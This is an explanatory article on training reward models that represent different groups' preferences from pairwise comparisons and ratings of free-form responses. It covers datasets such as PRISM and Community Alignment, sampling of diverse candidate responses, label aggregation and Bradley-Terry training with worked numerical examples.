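# Reward models for group preferences, trained on comparisons and ratings of free-form responses

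## What a group reward model is, and why free text is harder than survey answers

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and predicts, as a single number, how much people would like the response. Chatbot developers train reward models on human judgements, then use the scores to train a language model to give responses that people prefer, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Usually they use one reward model for everyone. A group reward model's score also depends on which group's preferences it is predicting, so the same response can score high for one country, religious community or online forum and low for another.

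*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot with two user bases that receives the message "I'm struggling with a loss." One user base would like a reply that affirms its faith and draws strength from it, while the other would like a secular reply, such as that healing takes time. If the two user bases are the same size and always choose opposite replies, a single reward model trained on everyone's choices will score the replies as equally good because the votes cancel out, even though no voter considers them equally good.

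### The pipeline and its notation

The base model, meaning the language model before any adaptation to a group, produces several responses to a prompt. People from the groups concerned judge them, and a reward model learns to predict those judgements. Developers can then use its scores to pick the best of several new samples each time a user from the group sends a prompt (best-of-n sampling), or to fine-tune the language model so that it produces well-liked responses without the reward model. Each step depends on the ones before it. If the base model only writes secular replies to the grieving user, no believer can choose a spiritual one, and as Zhang and colleagues point out, the data then contain no comparison from which any method could learn the difference.

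Let q be a prompt, r a response and g a group. The reward r_g(q, r) is a prediction of how much group g likes response r to prompt q. The letter r stands for a reward when its subscript is a group, and for a response everywhere else, including in r₁ and r₂, which are two responses to the same prompt. In the example, r_g is higher for the spiritual reply than for the secular one when g is the believers, and lower when g is the other user base. Much of the technical literature uses x for the prompt and y for the response.

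A policy, written π(r | q), is a language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses r to a prompt q. Fine-tuning changes the policy, while picking among its samples changes only which response the user sees. The reward model is often a language model too. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the common recipe, which is to replace a pretrained model's final output layer with one that outputs a single number.

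### Two kinds of judgement, and whose they are

Pairwise feedback is a judgement of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Liu and colleagues take an example from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), a collection of feedback from 1,500 participants on responses by many language models. In the example, a user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. The preferred response, from GPT-4, named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised the user to check recent sources. The other response, from an older model, Flan-T5-XXL, was only "Jacob Zuma".

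A comparison records only a prompt, two responses and a winner. It doesn't show why the second answer won, which may have been because it had the right name, was longer or was careful. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, call this the problem of preference attribution. The problem is more serious with groups. If the spiritual replies in a dataset are also the longer ones, a group that likes religious language and a group that likes long answers will make the same choices.

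Absolute feedback is a rating of one response on a scale, such as 1 to 7. PRISM also includes ratings, on a scale from 1 to 100, and links each one to a pseudonymous participant with a detailed profile. A believer might rate the spiritual reply 85 and the secular one 40 (invented figures). These ratings imply that the believer prefers the spiritual reply, but knowing only that preference would not be enough to recover the ratings.

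*Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) uses "group" for any collection of agents, from a demographic group down to a single persona. Here it means any set of people whose preferences one chooses to model together, such as a demographic group, a country or a user community. Groups overlap, since one person can be Brazilian, Catholic and over sixty. Their members also disagree. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) defines a population's preference between two responses as the probability that a randomly drawn member prefers the first, and the same definition works inside a group. If 70 of 100 believers prefer the spiritual reply and 30 prefer the other, the group's preference for the spiritual reply is 0.7.

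That disagreement is considerable in practice. Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from five countries, to choose among responses that expressed secular or traditional values on one axis, and self-expression or economic and physical security on the other. In every country most people clustered near the middle, but substantial numbers were clearly in each of the four corners, so a country is a rough unit. Finer groups are less mixed, but Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that each division leaves fewer respondents per group, and that a model can then exaggerate differences that the data do not support.

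### Why the early work used surveys

Zhao and colleagues wanted to adapt language models to many groups using little data from each, and they tested their idea on multiple-choice opinion surveys. They chose closed questions because evaluating diverse opinions through open-ended ones is complicated and often needs expensive human labels, while closed questions give a standard measure with less noise. They could also use existing surveys. They took 500 questions from OpinionQA, which draws on the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, with answers from 22 US demographic groups. They also took 2,554 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, which draws on Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey, with answers from 14 countries.

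Survey answers convert neatly into preference data. Each answer option counts as a response r, and the group's preference for it is the share of the group that picked it. The shares for one question add up to 1. A model that predicts preferences gives each option a raw score, and a softmax (raise e to the power of each score, then divide each result by their total) turns the scores into predicted shares that also add up to 1. The predicted shares can then be compared directly with the group's actual shares.

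In an invented example, 60, 30 and 10 per cent of a group answer "a lot", "a little" and "not at all", and a model's raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 become predicted shares of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. For ordered options like these, Zhao and colleagues measured the gap between predicted and actual shares by the Wasserstein distance, which is the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one set of shares into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves. They divided this distance, about 0.075 here, by the largest possible distance, which is 2 steps for three options, and subtracted the result from 1, giving a score of about 0.96. Their method, a small separate transformer that reads a few of a group's answers and predicts the rest, scored higher on this kind of measure than prompting and fine-tuning.

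Survey comparisons also have weaknesses, mostly when researchers put the questions to the language model directly. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) ran World Values Survey questions in three languages for five countries. The apparent similarity between models and people could come out too high or too low, depending on whether the model reasoned before it answered and how its answers were sampled. Two common distance measures also correlated only weakly with each other. Zhao and colleagues' small transformer predicts shares without sampling any answers, so the first finding applies more to the prompted models they compared it with, but the choice of distance measure affects the results for both.

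### What free text takes away

None of this carries over when the response is a paragraph the model has just written. First, there is no fixed list of options. Halpern and colleagues describe the space of candidate responses as effectively unbounded, with human feedback on only a sparse set of comparisons within it. A reward model must generalise from the responses people judged to unseen responses, from the prompts in the data to other prompts, and from the people who did the judging to a wider population. The survey models also had to generalise to new questions and new groups, but they were given every possible answer to each question.

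Without a fixed menu of answers, the softmax output no longer makes sense as a set of shares. Suppose a group likes the spiritual and the secular reply equally well. Both get the same score, so the softmax gives each 50 per cent. If the base model then produces a paraphrase of the secular reply with the same score, each of the three replies gets a third. Secular comfort has risen from a half to two thirds, although no one in the group has changed their mind. This is probably common, because language models tend to produce many variants of a few underlying answers, as Halpern and colleagues note when discussing near-duplicates. We can still rank the replies by score, but the percentages depend on what the base model happened to write.

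There is also nothing to compare the percentages with. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) notes that for many open-ended queries it is unclear whether any data on response frequencies exist. Pew can report what share of Hindus in the United States chose option A, but no one has a table showing how often they would use particular words to answer a grieving friend. Even such a table would describe how people write, which need not be what they like to read. Survey answers and judgements of responses also measure different things. A survey records what someone thinks about taxes, while a judgement records whether that person liked a particular text about taxes, including its tone, length and accuracy. Someone with firm views may well prefer an even-handed answer.

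Each free-form response is new, so a person has to read and judge it, usually for pay. For the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang and colleagues paid annotators between 28 and 90 US dollars an hour, depending on country and education, and collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people. Pew had already paid for its surveys and asked every group the same questions. In free-text data, people from different groups rarely judge the same responses. PRISM has one annotator per prompt, so it can't show what share of a group prefers a given response. Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each, but ten people spread evenly over five countries would be only two per country.

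Models can express different opinions in free text than in multiple choice. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, once as multiple choice and once as a request for free text such as a blog post, and told the models to take a side in both. Across ten wordings of each prompt, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the propositions in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with the same 19 in free text. Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any proposition. Both models are old, and the experiment did not involve any group's preferences, but it gives a reason not to assume that aligning a model to a group's survey answers will also align its free text.

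### Steering, matching and compromise

Pluralistic alignment research pursues several aims that share data and methods, so success at one is easily mistaken for success at another. One aim is to steer a model to a particular group, so that believers get the spiritual reply and secular users get the secular one. Sorensen and colleagues call this steerable pluralism. Another aim, which they call distributional pluralism, is to reproduce the spread of views in a population. If 40 per cent of the population would give the spiritual answer, the model gives it 40 per cent of the time. This is useful for simulating a survey but a strange way to treat a grieving person, who would get one reply or the other at random.

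Finding one response acceptable to many people is another goal. For example, a neutral reply might offer sympathy and mention neither faith nor its absence. Of 100 people, 40 might rank the replies spiritual, neutral, secular, and 40 might rank them the other way round. The remaining 20 put the neutral reply first and split evenly on the other two. The neutral reply then beats each rival by 60 votes to 40, while the spiritual and secular replies each average only 45 per cent of the votes. The neutral reply ranks first although only 20 people like it best. Halpern and colleagues show that a standard reward model trained on everyone's comparisons together ranks responses by exactly this average share of votes, assuming unlimited data and a reward that can take any value for each response. Pooled training therefore tends to favour compromise, even if nobody chose that goal. Wu and Bodhwani argue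 that one broadly acceptable response does not represent the range of preferences behind it. It also differs from what Sorensen and colleagues call Overton pluralism, where the answer sets out all the reasonable views, in this case both kinds of comfort.

A group reward model's job is to steer a language model to one group, which is the main subject here. This aim has been mixed from the start with another, matching the distribution of people's answers. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists Group Preference Optimization among the methods for steering, and lists OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA as benchmarks for matching distributions. Both labels fit, because on a survey one can steer to a group and then predict the spread of answers inside it. In free text, a system can steer to a group without reflecting the spread of preferences inside it.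 If the group splits 60 to 40 between two replies, a system that always returns the highest-scoring reply will give the majority's reply every time, and the minority will get nothing from the steering.

Zhao and colleagues only sketched an approach for free text, in an appendix. Their module would take a few of a group's pairwise comparisons as input and learn to predict which of two new responses the group prefers or, with absolute feedback, learn to predict the rating. Either way, its output could be used to select among samples, and its predicted scores could also serve as the reward for fine-tuning. They ran no experiments on this, and they left to future work how to represent a group's feedback on long responses and how to measure success.

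In the closest test so far, Ryan and colleagues rebuilt the module to predict which of two chatbot responses an individual user would prefer. It was right in about 54 to 58 per cent of cases, where guessing gives 50. The task was hard because they deliberately kept pairs on which automated judges disagreed, but the lower end of that range is within the margin of error of chance. None of these sources reports the corresponding figure for groups, so the case for the free-text version rests on evidence about its separate parts: the judgements that groups give, the rewards that models learn from them, and what happens when those rewards are used to select responses or train models.

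## Collecting judgements of free-form responses from different groups

Before collecting judgements, researchers have to decide whom to recruit, who writes the prompts, where the candidate responses come from and what to ask about them. The two main public datasets differ in these choices. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* covers many countries and contentious subjects, while Community Alignment, collected by Zhang and colleagues, has more judgements from each person and many people judging the same responses.

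| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 3,603, living in five countries |
| Collected | late 2023 | spring and autumn 2025 |
| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
| Language | almost all English | two thirds not English |
| Who wrote the prompts | participants | a language model, then participants |
| Candidates in the opening turn | up to four, from different models | four, all from one model |
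| Judgement | rating from 1 to 100 | choice of the best response |
| Total | 68,371 ratings | 233,319 comparisons |
| People per prompt | one | at least ten on 2,582 prompts |

### Recruiting people and writing prompts

PRISM recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Prolific could match samples to the census by age, gender and ethnicity in the UK and the US, so PRISM recruited 300 people from each. Elsewhere it ran 33 separate country studies so that countries with many Prolific workers wouldn't dominate the sample. The sample is broad but still skews white, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English. A reward model for Brazil trained on these data would reflect only the preferences of English-speaking Brazilians who take paid studies online.

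In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, participants wrote their own prompts. The team asked each of them for six conversations: two about anything, two about something connected to their values, and two about something controversial in their community. This produces realistic and contentious material, but it makes groups harder to compare, because two groups that rate a model differently may have asked it about different things. For example, older participants asked more about elections and travel than younger ones, and Black participants asked less about climate change than white ones. Some participants did ask about the same thing, such as the seven religious and seven irreligious participants who all asked whether God exists. People's ratings still differed within such clusters of near-identical prompts.

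For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues had a language model write 1,146 prompts and professional translators translate them into the other languages. Annotators worked through some of these before writing their own prompts. A fixed list lets many people judge the same responses, which is necessary for labelling a group's preferences. However, the instructions for generating the list excluded subjects including politics, mental health and human rights. The prompts that best show how opinion divides within a group are therefore everyday requests, such as for itineraries and product recommendations, on which groups may disagree least.

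A commercial vendor recruited the annotators, aiming to match each country's users of generative AI by age, gender, ethnicity and education, but fell well short. In India 69 per cent of annotators were men, people over 55 often needed help by video call to use the software, and everyone had to know some English because the instructions were in English. Zhang and colleagues ran a second wave of recruitment and then selected subsets totalling 2,215 people, balanced within each country by age, gender and ethnicity, though they could not balance education. They also removed more than 350 annotators who repeatedly failed checks, such as a test in which only one of the four responses was relevant to the prompt.

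### Turning ratings and choices into pairs

In the opening turn of a PRISM conversation, the participant saw responses from up to four of 21 models side by side and rated each with a slider running from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software hid the score so that participants would not anchor on earlier ones. The models were told to stay under 50 words so that length would not decide the ratings. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, and the participant rated two responses from it at each turn. The responses within these later pairs are more alike, so the opening turns are the most useful for learning preferences. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 opening-turn ratings and found a median gap of 52 points between the best and worst response in a conversation.

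Ratings convert easily into pairwise feedback. Suppose a participant rates four responses 85, 82, 60 and 40 (invented figures). These make six pairs, and the higher-rated response wins each one. A difference of 3 points may only reflect where the slider stopped, so the PRISM team treated gaps below a threshold of 5 points as ties when it ranked the models. Under that rule, only the pair rated 85 and 82 is a tie. Both ratings in a pair come from the same person, so generous and harsh raters produce the same kind of pairs. The conversion can't be reversed because it discards the sizes of the gaps. Two participants can produce the same pairs even if one rates the third response much closer to the first and the other rates it much closer to the fourth. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, trained models on PRISM data in pairwise form and brought back 530 of the original participants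 to judge them.

Community Alignment collects pairwise feedback directly. Annotators pick the best of four responses, which gives three pairs but doesn't rank the responses they rejected. The dataset would yield nearly 700,000 pairs, but this number overstates the evidence because the three pairs from each choice record a single decision. Annotators were instructed to follow their own preferences, not what the company or anyone else might value. They also explained 44 per cent of their choices in writing, which helps show why a response was preferred.

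### When the candidate responses are too alike

To find out how well the usual model-written candidates cover what people want, Zhang and colleagues compared them with the choices made in their survey of 15,000 people. The survey firm YouGov recruited 3,000 participants in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 prompts from a pool of 60, with four replies to each. One reply was the default from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The researchers chose the other three by hand. Usually, two of these took opposite ends of one of their value dimensions, either secular versus traditional or self-expression versus survival (economic and physical security), and the third was balanced.

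Choosing the secular or self-expression reply scored 1, the balanced reply 0.5, and the traditional or survival reply 0. A person's position on each dimension was the average of their scores. 21 models also wrote their own answers to the same prompts, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer leaned towards the secular or self-expression side, or towards the traditional or survival side, compared with the balanced reply. GPT-4o was right on 80 to 91 per cent of the hand-labelled replies, depending on the language and dimension.

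In English, almost all the models' scores fell in the secular and self-expression corner, and they matched only 41 per cent of the human preference scores. Zhang and colleagues calculated this figure by counting the people who scored at or above the lowest model score on both dimensions. The models' scores leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values.

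The 41 per cent describes the values people favoured when they chose one of the three replies other than Llama's default. It does not show that the other 59 per cent dislike what chatbots write. The main analysis left out choices of the default reply because including them would have given one side an extra option. Participants chose that reply 61 per cent of the time in the United States and 35 per cent in India, so many were evidently content with an ordinary model answer, perhaps for its style or usefulness.

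The more important result for data collection is that sets of candidate replies often included no traditional reply or no survival reply. Researchers usually draw several samples from a model independently, with some randomness in the choice of each word. Averaged across models, a set of four such samples contained at least one traditional reply only 15 per cent of the time, and at least one survival reply 30 per cent of the time. If every sample had the same independent chance of being traditional, that chance would be about 4 per cent, and a set would need about 23 samples to contain a traditional reply 60 per cent of the time, which is too many to ask an annotator to read. More randomness in the choice of words did not reliably help, since a model can phrase the same secular advice in many ways.

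Zhang and colleagues instead asked a model to write all four replies at once, with the instruction that they should "represent diverse values". A model that has written one secular reply is less likely to write another. They call this method negatively correlated sampling. It raised the share of sets with a traditional reply to 60 per cent and the share with a survival reply to 53 per cent, although the instruction named neither value. For Community Alignment, they used it for three of the four replies in the opening turn and added an ordinary Llama reply as the fourth. In later turns, they used it for all four.

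Training can't make up for missing candidate replies. For example, a simple reward model might score a reply by its general quality and add a bonus b if the reply is religious. When a believer chooses a religious reply over a secular one, the difference between the two scores includes b, so the choice is evidence that b is positive. When both replies are secular, neither score includes b, so every value of b fits the choice equally well, however many believers make it.

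Zhang and colleagues tested four ways of adapting a language model, and each runs into a version of this problem:

- Prompting with ten examples of preferred replies gives the model ten mostly secular examples.
- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the preferred replies, which are again mostly secular.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, and learns little about religion if neither is religious.
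- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several replies and reinforces the better ones, but a model that hardly ever writes a traditional reply gives it little to reinforce. The "group" in its name is a batch of samples and has nothing to do with groups of people.

They used PRISM's prompts with three sets of candidates: independent samples from one Llama model, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and negatively correlated samples, for which the same Llama model was asked for different answers. To isolate the effect of the candidates, they replaced human choices with an automated judge that always preferred one value. They then used the same judge to compare the adapted model with the original, so a model that had learned nothing would win half the time. Using 21 models helped far less than asking one model for different answers. For traditional values, a small Llama model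 trained with DPO on the first set won 49 per cent of comparisons, rising to 56 per cent with the second set and 81 per cent with the third. For survival values, the figures were 51, 62 and 81 per cent.

A few runs with ordinary candidates won 60 per cent or more, and the best reached 68, so "could not learn" is slightly too strong a summary. Even with diverse candidates, prompting for survival values won only 43 per cent with the small model and 53 with the large one. The experiment used no human preferences and tested only the two value dimensions, so it is stronger evidence that missing candidates block learning than that diverse candidates would help with other differences between groups.

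### From individual answers to a group label

Suppose 20 believers compare a spiritual reply with a secular one, and 12 prefer the spiritual reply. A researcher could record only that the spiritual reply won, record the share who preferred it (0.6), or keep all 20 answers and tag each with the group. The first option makes a vote of 12 to 8 look the same as a vote of 20 to 0. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper about disagreement between annotators, warns that aggregating labels this way rewards language models as much for decisive choices when agreement is low as when it is high. The other two options preserve the split and have the same effect under the standard training loss.

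The make-up of the sample also affects the label. If 70 per cent of Indian men and 40 per cent of Indian women preferred a reply (invented figures), a sample that was 69 per cent male would give a group preference of about 61 per cent. A sample with equal numbers of men and women would give 55 per cent. Researchers can correct for this by weighting women's answers more heavily, if they recorded gender and sampled enough women.

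Even a perfectly balanced sample has sampling error. If a share p of n randomly chosen members prefer a reply, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.6 and n = 20, the standard error is about 11 percentage points. A 95 per cent margin is about twice that, so the group's true preference could plausibly lie between 39 and 81 per cent. If it is 60 per cent, a panel of 20 will produce a majority for the wrong reply about 13 per cent of the time and a tie about 12 per cent of the time. A margin of 10 points requires about 92 people at a 60 per cent majority, or 96 if the group splits evenly, which is the safer number to plan for. Halving the margin to 5 points would require four times as many.

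Community Alignment's shared prompts each have at least ten raters. With ten raters and a 60 per cent majority, the standard error is 15 percentage points, even before dividing them into groups. Comparing two groups is harder because both labels are uncertain. With 96 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points.

Training a reward model does not require an accurate label for every prompt, because the model learns from patterns across many prompts and random errors tend to cancel. A researcher who can afford 1,000 judgements might well do better to collect one on each of 1,000 prompts than 20 on each of 50. PRISM's single judge per prompt is therefore less of a problem for training than for testing, which requires comparing the model's prediction with the actual share of the group that favours a response.

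The errors cancel only if the judgements come from enough different people. Suppose 20 believers each judge 50 prompts, and two answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, for instance because some people always like long replies. The usual correction divides the number of answers by 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so 1,000 answers give about as much information on the group's average taste as 170 independent ones. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found a related effect in tests of AI systems. When the analysis accounted for raters' behaviour across items, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, and from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset. Those numbers are for reliable tests and do not transfer directly to group labels, but they suggest that the simple formula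 is optimistic.

### Whether demographic labels make sensible groups

A precise group label is of little use if the group's members don't share preferences. Suppose one group prefers a spiritual reply to a secular one by 60 to 40, and another prefers the secular reply by the same margin. Two random members of the same group would agree 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), and two people from different groups 48 per cent, so knowing someone's group barely helps to predict their choice. If the splits were 90 to 10, the figures would be 82 and 18 per cent.

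The evidence on whether demographic groups differ in their judgements of free text is mixed. In PRISM, the ranking of the 21 models depended on where participants lived. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa than overall, and LLaMA 7B ranked seven places lower in Asia. But rankings from random samples of 100 people also varied a good deal, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

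The PRISM team also simulated small panels choosing one model for everyone. Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that people rated poorly. Panels of 100 American men tended to make worse choices for everyone else than representative panels of 100 did. Panels of 100 white Americans chose slightly better than representative panels for the population as a whole but worse for non-white Americans, a harm that an average over everyone would hide. No model was the favourite of a majority. The most popular one in the US sample had a 45 per cent chance of being someone's top choice in the opening turn.

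Zhang and colleagues found a very similar mix of values within each country. Survey data would lead one to expect larger differences, because the two value dimensions come from the World Values Survey, where they explain much of the variation between countries. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the topics, since the survey questions cover God, abortion and national pride, while their prompts were requests for things like travel tips. Nationality may matter more for a question about abortion than for one about public speaking.

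Chen and colleagues tried to predict PRISM participants' choices using personal information, including their stated priorities and their behaviour in other conversations. This raised accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of what everyone likes. People did differ consistently, especially in how much they cared about length, but six conversations were too few to measure one person's taste well. This is a reason to pool similar people, which gives more data for each estimate, but it doesn't favour grouping by nationality or age in particular. Some differences may also have been hidden because PRISM's candidate responses were similar to each other.

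A practical check on a proposed group is whether its members agree with each other more than with outsiders on prompts that weren't used to define the group. Groups based on religion, an online community or answers to a values questionnaire might pass this check even when groups based on nationality fail. PRISM records each person's religion and a free-text description of their values, so participants can be grouped by either. Community Alignment makes the check easier because it includes prompts shared between annotators.

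### Dividing a labelling budget between groups

Once the groups are fixed, the budget for judgements has to be divided between them. Suppose a population has a 90 per cent majority and a 10 per cent minority, both groups split 60 to 40 over a pair of replies, and there is money for 1,000 people to judge that pair. Recruiting in proportion to the population gives standard errors of 1.6 percentage points for the majority and 4.9 for the minority. Recruiting 500 from each gives 2.2 points for both. Equal numbers are therefore attractive when each group will get its own reward, because the minority's label becomes much more precise while the majority's becomes only slightly less so.

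Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, consider a cheaper arrangement in which a language model reads each person's profile and predicts all their choices, and human answers replace only some of the predictions. The predictions are worse for some people than for others, so the question is whose to replace. For each person i they define a utility Uᵢ, which is 1 minus the average squared error of that person's labels. A label from a human counts as having no error. They then choose the labels that maximise

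Σᵢ wᵢ (Uᵢ + ε)^ρ / ρ,

where wᵢ is the importance given to person i, ε is a small constant, and ρ, which is at most 1 (and uses a logarithm at 0), controls how much extra concern goes to people with poor labels. The value of buying one more answer from person i is then roughly proportional to

s × wᵢ × (Uᵢ + ε)^(ρ − 1),

where s is the expected error in the label it would replace, estimated with the help of larger language models. At ρ = 1 the last factor disappears, and only the error and the person's importance count. With ρ = −5 and ε = 0.5, the values in their main experiments, someone with a utility of 0.7 gets about 1.6 times the priority of someone at 0.8. Doubling the second person's importance would more than cancel that advantage.

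Their experiments used invented personas with synthetic preferences, and the favoured group was a random tenth of these personas. The dataset's own labels stood in for human answers, which were available for a fifth of the comparisons. With ρ = 1, doubling the favoured group's importance gave it more than a third of the budget and raised its average utility by 9 to 10 percentage points, but lowered everyone else's. The same doubling with ρ = −5 had a more moderate effect. Compared with treating everyone equally, the favoured group gained about 4 points and the overall average fell by 0.1 to 0.2.

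Much of this disappeared when Ding and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on the labels. Changing the priorities moved each measure of how well the model predicted preferences by at most 0.13 points in the two datasets where they tried it. Their way of choosing labels, which targets likely errors, beat random choice by at least 0.37 points in the same datasets. However, a random tenth of the personas need not share any preferences, so extra answers from some of them may do little to help the model predict what the others prefer. A group with common tastes could gain more from the same money, but testing that would require real people.

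## Learning a group's reward from pairwise comparisons

A comparison records only a winner, but a reward model has to output a number. The usual link between them is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a member of group g prefers response r₁ to r₂ depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(r₁ beats r₂) = σ(r_g(q, r₁) − r_g(q, r₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A reward difference of 0 gives 50 per cent, 1 gives 73 per cent and 2 gives 88 per cent. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that the formula follows from assuming that a person's liking for a response is its reward plus random noise, and that they choose the response they like more. The formula is exact if the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve.

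### One training step by hand

Training looks for the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. This is the same as minimising the sum, over all comparisons, of

loss = −log σ(r_g(q, winner) − r_g(q, loser)).

Suppose that partway through training, a reward model for believers scores the spiritual reply 0.2 and the secular reply 0.8, and a believer then picks the spiritual one. The spiritual reply's score minus the secular reply's is −0.6, so the model gave this choice a probability of about 0.35, and the loss is about 1.04. The slope of the loss is −(1 − 0.35) = −0.65 with respect to the spiritual reply's score and +0.65 with respect to the secular reply's. A gradient step of size 0.5 raises the spiritual reply's score by about 0.32 and lowers the secular reply's by the same amount, to 0.52 and 0.48. The probability of the believer's choice rises to 0.51, and the loss falls to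 0.67. If the model had already given the choice a probability of 0.95, the slopes would have been only 0.05 in size, and the scores would hardly have changed.

Real reward models don't store a separate score for each response. In the simplest version that Liu and colleagues describe, the language model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, φ(q, r), and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The training step then changes the weights by

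0.5 × 0.65 × (φ(q, winner) − φ(q, loser)).

Features that the two replies share cancel out. Every feature on which they differ gets some of the credit, including length if the spiritual reply is longer. The new weights also change the scores of responses that nobody has judged. This allows the model to generalise, but it can also cause the model to predict wrongly that believers like long replies.

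### Why scores don't compare across prompts or groups

If we add 100 to both scores in the example, the difference is still −0.6 and the loss is still 1.04. The same holds for any constant c(q) added to the scores of all responses to prompt q, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states in a general proposition. More comparisons can't determine c(q), because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt.

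A score of 3 for a reply to the grieving user and 1 for a travel itinerary therefore doesn't mean that the group likes the first one more. Scores can't be compared between groups either. If the spiritual reply scores 3 for believers and 1 for secular users, adding 5 to all the secular users' scores would fit their votes equally well. The constants that end up in a trained network's scores depend on its starting weights and on how it generalises. Developers can subtract the average score of a fixed set of responses to each prompt, which shows how a response compares with the others in the set, but not whether the group likes any of them.

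Gaps between scores can be compared across groups as predictions of votes. A gap of 1.5 in one group predicts a majority of 82 per cent, and a gap of 0.4 in another predicts 60 per cent. The gap measures how much a group's members agree, not how strongly they feel. It will be large if they all mildly prefer the same reply, and small if they are split between two passionate camps. Careless judgements also shrink the gap, so some of the models that Liu and colleagues review multiply the reward difference by a number for each annotator that is larger for people whose choices follow the rewards more closely.

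### Votes, shares and ties

Suppose again that 12 of 20 believers prefer the spiritual reply, and let d be its reward minus the secular reply's. With one label per voter, the total loss is

−12 log σ(d) − 8 log σ(−d).

Using the share who preferred the spiritual reply as a single soft label gives

−0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log σ(−d).

The first is 20 times the second, so both are lowest at d = log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, where the predicted share is exactly 0.6. The two methods differ only when some pairs have more voters than others. One label per voter gives a pair with 20 voters 20 times the weight of a pair with one voter, while soft labels give both pairs equal weight unless the developer multiplies each pair's loss by its number of voters.

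With a majority label, the loss is just −log σ(d), which keeps falling as d grows, so training widens the gap as far as the network allows. Majority labels can also change which reply comes first. Suppose 100 members of a religious group judge three replies: one quotes scripture, one mentions prayer and one is secular. 51 members rank them in that order, 44 rank them prayer, secular, scripture, and 5 rank them secular, prayer, scripture. The scripture reply beats each of the others by 51 to 49, so majority labels put it first even though 49 members like it least. Soft labels put the prayer reply first. It wins 49 per cent of votes against scripture and 95 per cent against the secular reply, an average of 72 per cent, while scripture averages 51. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems train on majority labels, and point out that this amounts to the Copeland rule, which ranks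 candidates by how many head-to-head contests they win.

Soft labels record the size of the majority, but a Bradley-Terry model can express disagreement only as a smaller gap between scores, as Fang and colleagues note. A small gap may mean that members are divided or that they hardly care. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of detecting sexism in Arabic comments, classifiers trained on soft labels were only slightly better than a simple word-based baseline at telling contested comments from unanimous ones. These were text classifiers, not reward models, but they faced a similar problem, so the result suggests modest expectations for soft labels in reward models too.

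The simplest way to handle a tie is to give half a vote to each response. If 10 people prefer the spiritual reply, 4 prefer the secular one and 6 call it a tie, the soft label is 13/20 = 0.65. A more elaborate option is the Rao-Kupper model from 1967, which *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) writes in terms of rewards. If d is now r₁'s reward minus r₂'s, r₁ wins with probability σ(d − α), r₂ wins with probability σ(−d − α), and they tie otherwise. With α = 0.5, responses with equal rewards tie 24 per cent of the time, and responses whose rewards differ by 2 tie 11 per cent of the time. Unlike half votes, the model can distinguish a group that is indifferent from one that is evenly split.

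It isn't clear that an extra parameter for ties is worth having. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports benefits from modelling ties, but had no human-labelled preference data that included them. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) found that another tie model, Davidson's, fitted its data clearly worse than simple conventions such as counting a tie as half a win for each side, though its data came from contests between algorithms, not human judgements. For group rewards, counting a tie as half a vote for each response seems a reasonable default.

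### Judging two responses together

The module that Zhao and colleagues sketched for free text is instead a binary classifier. It takes a few of the group's comparisons (the context examples) together with two new responses, and outputs f(r₁, r₂), the probability that the group prefers r₁. It does not score each response separately.

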